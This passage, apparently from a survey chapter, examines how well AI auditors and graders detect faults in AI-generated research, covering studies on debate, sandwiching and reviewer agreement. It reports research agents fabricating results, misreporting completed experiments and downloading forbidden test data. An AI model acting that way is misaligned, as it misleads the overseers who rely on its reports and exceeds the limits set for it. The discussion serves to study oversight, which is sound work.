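The size of *p* depends on what counts as a fault. In *FARS* (2026), human reviewers checked the claims in an automated research system's papers against code, logs and raw outputs. Of 282 reviews, 16.7% recorded a formal integrity violation, but 44.0% described at least one integrity problem, most often a badly designed experiment. The next table applies the formula to both shares and to the 10% in the example.

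| Share of projects that are faulty | Real flags, paper alone (2025) | Real flags, with record (2025) | Real flags, with record (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 22% | 35% |
| 16.7% | 18% | 34% | 50% |
| 44% | 45% | 67% | 80% |

The paper-alone column barely differs from the share of faulty projects, so a flag from that auditor carries almost no information. With the record, a flag roughly doubles or triples the odds of a fault, or raises them further, which makes the auditor useful for deciding what to check first. Someone who examined only the 348 flagged projects would catch 78 of the 100 faulty ones with about a third of the work of examining all 1,000. Rejecting a paper because of a flag would be indefensible, since almost four in five flagged projects are not faulty.

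All of this assumes that the auditor looks for a single fault. Suppose it checks for all four in a project that is sound in every respect. If its false alarms are independent, the project gets through with probability

0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73 = 0.23,

so the auditor would flag 77% of entirely sound projects. The real figure would be lower if the same projects tend to attract several false alarms. Still, each fault added to the checklist makes the false-alarm problem worse.

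### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults can't show what agents do wrong by themselves. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this using ResearchArena, a light set of instructions that lets ordinary coding agents carry out whole research projects. Three agents each attempted 13 computer science topics three times, producing 117 papers with code and logs.

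The papers went through three kinds of review. First, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, scored them on the ten-point scale of a leading machine-learning conference, using only the papers. Then the three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the project's files. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper together with its files and the AI reviews, looking for three kinds of failure.

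| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Change when reviewers saw the files | −0.85 | −0.42 | −0.86 |
| Fabrication: the paper contradicts the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Underpowered: too few datasets, models or repetitions | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

On the paper alone, Claude Code's work looked as good as the average human submission to the conference, which the same reviewer scored at 5.42. The files gave a worse picture. Kimi Code in particular invented results and reported comparisons with methods it had never run. (The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken.)

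The files can't be assumed to explain the whole drop in scores, because the reviewers also changed, and the three agents may mark more harshly than the Stanford system. But a uniformly harsher panel would lower every score equally, and Codex, whose papers matched their files best, saw its scores fall only half as much as the others' did. This is consistent with the files having mattered. However, Codex was also one of its own reviewers, and Claude Code's scores fell as much as Kimi Code's despite far fewer contradictions.

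Comparing scores within each type of review is more convincing. Some topics needed graphics processors (GPUs), and others needed only ordinary processors. The Stanford system scored Codex and Kimi Code higher on the GPU topics than on the others, while the reviewers with access to the files scored all three agents lower on the GPU topics. Harsher marking alone would not reverse the order of the two kinds of topic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that papers on the GPU topics, which belong to well-established fields, look more polished but that their experiments are harder to run correctly. Isolating the effect of the files would require giving the same reviewers the same papers with and without the files, as Luo and colleagues did.

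The three failures also differ in how easily a reader can detect them without the working record. A reader can often see from the paper alone that a study used one small dataset and a single run. But a reader needs the files to find contradictions between them and the paper, and to find most abandoned plans, such as the four experiments that the completion checker missed when it reported 41 of 41.

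ResearchArena also shows that the share of an auditor's flags that are real depends heavily on which agent did the work. If an auditor detected these contradictions at the same 2025 rates for both agents, about 12% of its flags on Codex's papers would be real, compared with 90% of its flags on Kimi Code's.

### Stronger auditors

Newer models do much better on some planted faults. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves its complete state after every query, and audit agents that can search the saved record and rerun parts of it. They took 50 claims from the system's final report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 when it had the record and 0.268 when it had only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have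 scored 0.67, so the auditor with only the report must have missed most of the altered ones.

Part of the improvement over Luo and colleagues surely comes from the stronger model, but the task was also easier. Queen and colleagues altered the report but not the record, so an auditor could still look up the true number. Detecting leakage is harder because an auditor has to read the code and understand that the experiment was unfair.

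Dong (2026) tested these two situations separately in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. A fixed program checked whether the numbers in a report could be traced to their sources. It flagged all 49 reports inconsistent with their sources, but none of the 25 fabrications in which everything agreed. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason in 21 cases. A fixed program is therefore enough to detect the first kind of fault, and it never flagged sound work in the studies that used both methods. Detecting the second kind requires judgement, which also produces false alarms.

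False alarm rates vary widely with the material and the instructions. On scientific code, Dong cut the share of correct programs that the auditor flagged from 68.7% to 36.0% by focusing the task on one step. On datasets, the auditor and a program that checked the data against its documentation together caught 112 of 140 faulty items and flagged only 2.9% of clean ones. At those rates, about three quarters of the flags would be correct even if only one item in ten were faulty.

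Keeping a record is also not enough if the evidence is hard to find in it. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on two other research systems, and the auditors did worse. One of the systems, Kosmos, had recorded the true share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band, but its summary of the data only pointed to another file. Three of six auditors missed the change in the report from 44.3% to 58.7%. With the other system, a general coding agent, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Queen and colleagues have an interest in showing that their own system keeps better records, but the examples are specific enough to be persuasive.

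They also tested the audit agents with human reviewers. Eight reviewers had an hour to find errors planted in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. The four who had the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, and the four who also had the full record and an audit agent found an average of 3.50. The gap is striking for such a small study, but it reflects the combined benefit of the record and an AI assistant. A third group with the record and no assistant would have separated the two effects.

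The most persuasive case was a fault that nobody had planted. While examining an earlier run on the same protein task, an audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of the test data, which the system had been told to avoid. A paper based on that run would have reported an excellent score. The researchers restored the project to its state before the round with the download, blocked the download and ran the rest again.

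### Are planted faults like real ones?

A detection rate for planted faults depends on what the researchers plant. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of reviewing systems on astrophysics and machine learning papers with inserted errors of graded severity. Nearly every system found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The best systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. Researchers could therefore change an auditor's score a good deal just by changing the mix of subtle and blatant errors.

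The type of error also affects whether it can be found in the finished work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave several AI systems only the papers. The best system found 71 errors and all of them together found 93, far better than Luo and colleagues' auditor, which did little better than guessing. Litvak's errors were in the text of the papers, where a careful reader could find them. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which is consistent with Queen and colleagues' test, where the auditors missed a deleted warning. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the best system may have found some of its 71 errors by flagging nearly everything.

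Luo and colleagues' results suggest that planted faults are easier to find in a record than natural ones. Adding logs and code raised accuracy by 34.5 and 24.5 points for the two planted faults, leakage and metric misuse, but by only 15 and 16.5 points for the two that occurred naturally. This is weak evidence because there were only two faults of each kind, and leakage, planted or not, may be easier to see in code than a poor choice of benchmark. But a planted fault is usually a single edit to otherwise normal work, and may stand out more than a natural fault, which can be spread over many small decisions that each look reasonable.

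Errors that people have already found in published papers would make a more realistic test. But nobody knows all the errors in a paper, and a model that finds a new one gets marked down for it.

### When the clean sample isn't clean

That last problem affects planted-fault studies too, because the researchers know which faults they added but not which were already there. In Queen and colleagues' study, the reviewers with audit agents submitted 33 findings, of which 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 could be false alarms or real mistakes in the AI-written paper.

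The effect on the false-alarm rate is easy to estimate. Suppose that 10% of the supposedly sound projects in the 2025 study actually had the fault in question, and the auditor detected it there at the usual rate of 78.3%. Then the measured false-alarm rate of 30% would consist of

0.10 × 0.783 + 0.90 × *f* = 0.30,

which gives a true rate *f* of about 25%. Hidden faults therefore make a good auditor look worse than it is.

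If auditors choose the clean examples they are tested on, the test mostly measures reliability, meaning whether they agree with their own earlier verdicts. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a set of agents that write and check papers. In one test, its developers planted errors in a finished paper and reran the auditors three times, using sentences the auditors had passed in the original run as controls. Any fault the auditors missed in the original run therefore counts as clean. They get credit for missing it again, and if they flag it in a rerun, that counts as a false alarm. The developers also had two people check five finished papers for remaining errors, which is better evidence because the people didn't start from the auditors' verdicts.

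### Faults that nobody named

Luo and colleagues told their auditor which faults to look for. For selection after the fact, for example, they instructed it to check whether the logs contained several runs and whether the paper reported only the one with the best test score. The detection rate of 78.3% therefore measures how well a model detects faults specified in advance. Luo and colleagues describe the auditor as a set of rule-guided prompts, not a general-purpose auditor, and warn that it may miss unfamiliar faults or ones that leave no trace in the logs and code.

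The researchers discovered the dataset fabrication because some accuracies were impossibly high and they checked the code to find out why. An auditor checking strictly for the original four faults could have correctly passed those projects on all four counts and missed the fabrication, since nobody had written a rule for it.

Queen and colleagues' human reviewers had the more open task of finding whatever was wrong with the paper. Their results are encouraging, but every planted error misrepresented what the code or logs contained, so comparing the paper with the record was always the right strategy. In a harder test, one team would plant several kinds of faults, including bad experiments that the paper reports accurately, and a second team would build the auditor without knowing which kinds had been planted.

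## Can a grader tested where answers are known be trusted where they are not?

To measure a grader's error rates, researchers need work whose faults they already know. People who then use the grader on work that nobody can check are inferring that it will do well there because it did well on a similar task. Researchers can measure how well it did on the first task, but whether the two tasks are similar in the ways that matter is usually a judgement, and most of the uncertainty comes from that judgement.

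### What has to hold

Bowkis and colleagues analyse a closely related inference, in which developers train an AI agent on a task they can supervise and hope it will also do well on one they can't. Their account applies to graders too, since grading research is itself a fuzzy task. Suppose a laboratory wants a grader that can judge whether a new experiment really reveals if a model is honest, and tests it on old honesty experiments with known flaws. Three things must then be true:

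- Graders that are good at finding the known flaws are also good at judging new experiments.
- This link survives when the experiments come from the newer agents that the laboratory will actually use.
- The grader performs as well on that new material as it did in the test.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two conditions, because developers can keep training a system on data from real use. This helps a grader only if some of the real work has known answers.

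Measuring the link between the two tasks directly would mean running many graders on both and seeing whether those that do better on A also do better on B. If nobody can mark B, half of the data are missing, and more testing on A can't supply them. For example, suppose a grader finds 95% of clerical faults, such as numbers that don't match the logs, but only 20% of conceptual ones, such as an experiment that can't answer its own question. If 90% of the faults in the test are clerical, its detection rate is

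0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5%.

If only 30% of the faults in the target work are clerical, the rate is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 42.5%.

Another grader that finds 87.5% of both kinds would get the same test score and be twice as good in use.

Reporting separate rates for each kind of fault or task makes this less likely. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a model that checked software repairs was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. Estimating its error rates issue by issue, rather than pooling them, cut the error of the paper's forecasts from 5.35 to 2.74 points. But evaluators can correct only for differences they have noticed and can recognise in the target work.

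Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a stand-in. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or they could get better at judging the target task itself. Each available stand-in preserves a different part of the target task.

| Stand-in | What it shares with the target | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Work that experts can mark but the supervisors can't | Supervisors who can't tell who is right | Work that is beyond the experts too |
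| Research finished after the model's training data end | An open-ended question and a result the model hasn't seen | Problems that people haven't managed to solve |
| Questions that time will settle | Nobody knows the answer when the grader judges it | Questions that never get an answer |
| Easier versions of the same task | Subject and format | The difficulty |

### Work that only experts can mark

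Researchers call the first design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between a non-expert's and an expert's. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, the non-expert supervises the model using an oversight method, and an expert who took no part evaluates the result. If the method works, the result should come close to what expert supervision would have achieved.

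Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question an OpenAI chat model, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Talking to the model raised the participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, which was below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its answer every time.

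An earlier sandwiching experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging. People working with a model did better than either did alone, apparently because they cross-examined it. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so the method may have passed its test because of an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

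Evidence that an oversight method works with human judges is weak evidence that it works with AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate, in which two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. The questions were about little-known technologies, and by design about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but still not much better than guessing. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

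All these experiments also use questions whose answers experts know. The strong model may have learned those answers from textbooks, and a debater that argues for the right answer can draw on what it learned. In the target setting, where nobody has solved the problem, neither debater has such knowledge.

### Easier versions of the same task

A grader can learn from easy problems and then mark hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) did this with step checkers in mathematics. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) measured how well easy training examples substitute for hard ones when a model has to answer hard questions:

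share recovered = (score after easy training − score without training) / (score after hard training − score without training).

If a model scores 50% untrained, 70% after training on hard data and 66% after training on easy data, the easy data recover 80% of the benefit. The paper found that easy data recovered between 70% and 100%, with signs that this share fell when the gap in difficulty was large. It could test this only on questions that people had labelled reliably. It also found that several sensible measures of difficulty gave different results for which questions were hardest, so an evaluator may not know how much harder the target task is than the tested one.

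Training also transfers better from hard problems to easy ones than the reverse. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems solved 94.5% of the easiest, but a model trained on the easiest level solved only 52% of the hardest. These models were solving problems rather than grading solutions, but anyone who tests a grader on easy versions of a task and then trusts it on hard ones is relying on the weaker, easy-to-hard direction.

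Two equally difficult tasks can also differ in how easy they are to check. Someone can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve it, but checking an answer about an obscure battle takes roughly the knowledge needed to give one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a cluster of easy-to-check tasks and a cluster of hard-to-check ones. It also found that models checked answers more accurately on tasks that models were better at solving. So a grader that does well on puzzles may do much worse on questions of fact, even if both are equally hard for models.

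### Questions that time will settle

Anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known, and researchers have used forecasts to test the Martingale Score, a measure of coherence discussed later. Answers to unsolved technical questions can also be checked later, although nobody knows when.

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI graders on questions with known answers, then used them on questions without. They collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and built the graders to screen models' attempts at them. They chose a grader using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers, and checked that the graders behaved similarly on 30 answered questions from Stack Exchange. On the exam, 31% of the answers their three-stage grader passed were right. For a stricter version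 that combined two models, the figure was 40%.

The three-stage grader then screened answers to the unsolved questions. Answers to 144 questions passed. Of the 91 that people managed to check, ten (11%) were right.

This looks like a failure of transfer, but it may not be one. The published figures imply that, on the exam, the grader passed about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, and that 13% of all the answers were right. Suppose those two pass rates stayed the same on the unsolved questions, but only 4% of the answers were right. The share of passes that are right would then be

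0.04 × 0.34 / (0.04 × 0.34 + 0.96 × 0.11) = 11%,

which is what the human checkers found. The grader could be exactly as good as before and merely have fewer right answers to find, or it could have got worse. To decide between these explanations, people would have to check a sample of the answers it rejected as well.

Nie and colleagues did this on a small scale. People marked four models' answers to 25 of the questions, 100 answers in all, and agreed with the grader on 98. But they judged only one of the answers correct, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with them on 99.

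One failure does seem specific to the target. The grader didn't notice that many of the wrong answers it passed cited references that don't exist. Models probably invent few references when answering exam questions with short answers, so the stand-in would hardly have tested whether the grader could catch them. Models have improved a great deal since this study, but a newer grader chosen on the same exam could still miss invented references.

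### Research that the model hasn't seen

A finished but unpublished study provides an open-ended question, an answer that an agent can't look up, and people who have already spent months on the problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call testing an agent on such a study a shadow evaluation. They preferred it to ordinary peer review partly because peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

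Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One question was whether the personas of language models can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the models' weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data whose correct labels are unknown. The agents had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and internet access. Researchers who had written the original papers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

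The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, and were confident in both scores. The agent working on the detector tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no internal signal would work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents did handle all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and each produced a minor finding that interested the reviewers.

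Twelve of the project's collaborators forecast how the agents would do before seeing any results. Their median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%. Two rejections are only weak evidence against that estimate, because if it applied to each paper separately and the outcomes were independent, both papers would be rejected with probability 0.7² = 49%. The forecasts about engineering were less accurate, since nine of eleven respondents expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

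The study also contains a small test of AI graders. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form assessed the drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, for instance that the personality traits looked hand-picked. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish its accuracy, because both papers were bad and a grader that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Running the AI reviewer on the two original papers could provide the missing comparison. If it rejected those too, its agreement with the experts would be weak evidence that it can judge quality.

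Graders of the working record could be tested the same way. The agent studying personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. A good process grader should give a lower score for that, and the authors' reviews provide an independent verdict to compare the score with. Estimating how closely the grader's scores match the reviews would take many more than two projects.

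The authors are unusually well qualified reviewers, but they aren't neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they designed the study. The bigger problem for the transfer argument is that such reviewers exist only because people have already done the research. Suitable studies are also scarce, because each new model needs research more recent than its training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running experiments on weaker models with earlier cutoffs. This makes more finished research available, but it tests a different model from the one people want to use.

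### Checking parts of the target itself

Lee and colleagues grade open problems directly, which avoids much of the inference from problems with known answers. Each scientist who proposed a follow-up study also stated what it would have to do to succeed. A model turned these conditions into grading questions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the questions and task descriptions. For example, one draft question required a particular software setting. The scientist replaced the setting with the physical condition it enforces, that an isolated atom has zero energy, so an agent could meet the requirement in another way.

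The questions form three gates, which check whether the submission is honest, whether it is complete enough to grade, and whether it meets the scientist's standard. The AI grader answered every question four times, and a question passed if at least three of the four votes were for a pass. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the first gate, one passed the second and none passed the third. In 128 submissions, files or records required by the completeness gate, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. When a gate required only 90% of its questions to pass, four of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers met the scientists' standard.

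This method can work without a reference answer because it checks conditions that good science must meet. If a paper claims experiments that never ran, it fails even if its conclusions about plasma physics are correct. But a paper could meet every condition and still be poor science, so the method is more useful for rejecting papers than for endorsing them.

To check the grading, each scientist reviewed three anonymous AI-written papers. The grader agreed with them fully on whether a paper had met its goal but much less on scientific quality. One disagreement shows why. A scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. The grader had judged the discussion substantive because it contained detailed comparisons with earlier methods, but those comparisons didn't give the explanation the scientist wanted.

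This check has a great advantage over a stand-in because it took place on the target task. But it relied on experts' opinions of research whose correct results nobody knows. Like the shadow evaluations, it also didn't test whether the grader would recognise a success, because the grader passed no paper at the third gate. The scientists read papers from only three agents, and these didn't include GPT-6-Astra, which came closest.

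Experts can sometimes provide partial answers to questions that they can't solve. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such exclusions to evaluate AI systems without a full answer key. In the simplest case, each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer will then be the excluded option a third of the time, so

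error rate = 3 × (share of answers that the experts rule out).

If the experts rule out 10% of a system's answers, about 30% are wrong. This estimate assumes that experts exclude wrong options at random, which real experts don't do. If they tend to exclude obvious mistakes that the system also avoids, the estimate will be too low. Exclusions can still expose some of a grader's errors, since a grader should never pass an answer that an expert has reliably ruled out.

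### Does success on many stand-ins help?

Even if every stand-in is imperfect, one could still trust a grader that succeeds on all of them. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of the success rate, a grader that succeeds on 20 out of 20 tasks has a 21/22 probability, or about 95%, of succeeding on the next.

The rule assumes that the next task comes from the same pool as the others. But the evaluators could test the grader only on tasks they could check, and they want to use it on one they can't. Suppose one person believes the grader works everywhere, and another believes it works only where people can check the answers. Both expect it to succeed on every task people can check, so a twenty-first success gives neither a reason to change their mind.

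Bowkis and colleagues similarly question the hope that training on more and more checkable tasks will produce agents that are good at everything else. Models have become good at writing, which has no clear criteria, but this doesn't show that they can learn tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because people judge writing well enough to give useful feedback.

Some evidence suggests that checkable tasks differ from others in relevant ways. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) examined 28 tasks on which people's preferences partly agree, and estimated how much of the shared preference on each task could be captured by explicit criteria and how much by verifiable checks. The two shares had a rank correlation of 0.63, so tasks whose quality is harder to put into words also tend to be harder to check. Part of this correlation comes from the method,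 because the share captured by checks can't exceed the share captured by criteria.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests how a lack of known answers could affect a grader. It studies AI judges that inspect an agent's work after receiving a cue about how good the work is. When a test suite gives a clear result, the judge can weigh that result against the cue. When the evidence is spread over files, databases and a vague specification, the judge has more choice about what to inspect, and the cue can influence both what it inspects and how it interprets what it finds. This is the paper's interpretation, not a measured effect. Without an outside check, the paper could measure how far a cue moved a verdict but couldn't be sure that the verdict had become wrong. The bias may therefore be largest on tasks that lack such a check, where it is also hardest to measure.

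Still, the objection is weaker for questions that have a definite answer nobody has confirmed yet. A mathematical argument is the same before and after someone confirms it, so a grader that can follow its steps afterwards could have followed them before. For such questions, broad success on similar questions with known answers is good evidence that the grader can be trusted. It is much weaker evidence for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, because the same human errors may have shaped both the grader's training and the marking of the most similar tasks available for testing it.

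### Which results should change our confidence?

A stand-in is useful if a grader that works everywhere would probably score differently on it from a grader that works only on checkable tasks. Researchers could order stand-ins by how hard they are to check, based for instance on how long experts need or how often they disagree at first. They could then forecast the grader's error rates on the harder ones before running the test. If its detection rate is 90%, 86% and 82% at three successive levels, a linear forecast for the fourth is 78%. A result close to that would give some reason to extrapolate one level further, while a result of 50% would show that extrapolating by even one level is unsafe.

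A grader that does well on one benchmark can score far lower on another. One leading step checker's score fell from 87 to 71 across the four parts of ProcessBench, then to 37 on Hard2Verify, which is harder and more strictly marked.

The forecasts should also cover changes in the system under evaluation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues with four kinds of oversight game, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. A grader tested only on work by last year's agents may therefore do worse on work by next year's.

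Knowing why a grader succeeds can justify more confidence in it than seeing it succeed again. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model propose answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was right. For three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard the critic as well as the proposer. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them, while neither was true of the other two pairs.

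With five pairs, this is a hypothesis, and Elasky and colleagues say that its extension to fuzzier subjects is untested. But evaluators can apply it to a task without answers by reading the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If it doesn't, they have a reason to distrust its verdicts. Even if it does, they still need other evidence that the critic assesses the work better than the judge does, which they can't measure directly on the target task.

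## How much does agreement among graders show?

When no one can check a piece of work against a known correct answer, evaluators usually measure agreement instead. They ask several experts or AI graders to judge the work and count how often their verdicts match. Graders may agree because each recognised the right answer or because the same thing misled them all, and their agreement is good evidence only in the first case.

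### How closely experts agree with one another

Experts who assess research agree only loosely. Jiang and Ng, in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, tested an AI reviewer on 147 submissions to the 2025 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Two human reviewers' scores for the same paper had a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Agreement at journals is also low. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.17. According to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), when one reviewer prefers one of two conference papers, an independent reviewer shares that preference 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

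The AI reviewer's scores correlated 0.42 with a single human's, which Jiang and Ng take as a sign that it is approaching human-level performance. More precisely, it predicts one reviewer's score about as well as another reviewer does, and that is a low bar. Suppose each human score is the sum of a part that all reviewers share and some noise of their own. The correlation between two reviewers is then the square of each reviewer's correlation with the shared part, so

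correlation of one reviewer with the shared part = √0.41 = 0.64.

A grader that measured the shared part perfectly would therefore correlate 0.64 with a single reviewer. The shared part may also reflect something other than quality. If reviewers all favour fashionable topics, that preference raises their agreement, and an AI that has learned to imitate their scores, as this one had, may learn the same preference.

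Averaging several reviewers' scores removes some of the noise, but discussion doesn't seem to. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that when two committees at NeurIPS 2021 assessed the same papers, the committees' mean scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. In an experiment on grant review, discussion brought the scores within each panel closer together but moved different panels' scores further apart. Agreement that graders reach by talking shouldn't count as extra evidence, and neither should agreement among AI graders that read each other's verdicts before giving their own.

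Choosing reviewers more carefully may not increase their agreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. Most of the factors they examined, including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, had small effects on agreement.

Some studies use the conference's final decision as the standard instead. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) did this for 8,015 ICLR papers that had received both human reviews and reviews that a detector classed as AI-generated. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time. But both kinds of review were part of the process that led to the decision, so the decision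 isn't an independent standard. The same gap would appear if the committees simply gave more weight to the human reviews.

### Does a preferred review contain correct criticism?

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on draft papers before the authors submit them to a journal. The study covered 124 drafts and 134 human reviews, since ten drafts had two. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every draft under two conditions, once with only the instructions the human reviewers received, and once with web access and a prompt written for it.

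GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI review won in 132 of the 134 pairs, and the other two had no consistent winner. Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each without knowing that an AI had written one of the reviews. They chose the AI review 26 times out of 30, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Length and polish don't seem to explain the preference. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI kept its lead among reviews of similar length, and after the researchers had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

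But a preference between two reviews can't show that their criticisms are right. The editors hadn't read the manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 ranked the reviews without them. If a review objects that an analysis ignores differences between villages, a judge who sees only the review can tell that this would be a serious fault, but not whether the analysis has it. In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs when given the full manuscript. That answers part of the objection, but one AI model might still find another's mistaken criticisms convincing because it would have made them itself.

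The best evidence on correctness is a separate check of the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. EconoTimes reports that this check found an error in 57 of 1,039 cases for the AI (5.5%) and in 152 of 956 for the human experts (15.9%). But a claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. A reviewer could wrongly say that a sample is too unrepresentative to support the conclusion without contradicting anything in the paper. So the check shows that the AI described the papers more accurately, but it is weaker evidence that the AI's objections were sound.

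Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that an AI model drew up the dimensions on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The developers of the CMU Paper Reviewer, another AI system, took a more direct approach by having scientists judge each criticism separately. On whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, far below 132 out of 134, though the models, papers and human reviewers were all different. Some criticisms can also be tested without relying on anyone's opinion, as when the authors rerun the analysis with the village differences included to see whether the conclusion still holds.

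### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Statisticians have methods for estimating accuracy from agreement without any labels. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979, for doctors who assess the same patients, and Hui and Walter published a related one for diagnostic tests in 1980.

The idea is easiest to see with graders who answer yes or no and are equally accurate on both kinds of case. If two of them have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

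agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂),

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

One agreement rate can't determine two accuracies, but three graders give three agreement rates for three unknowns. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of cases, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64 for A, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. (Graders who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree equally often, so the method also has to assume that they are better than chance.)

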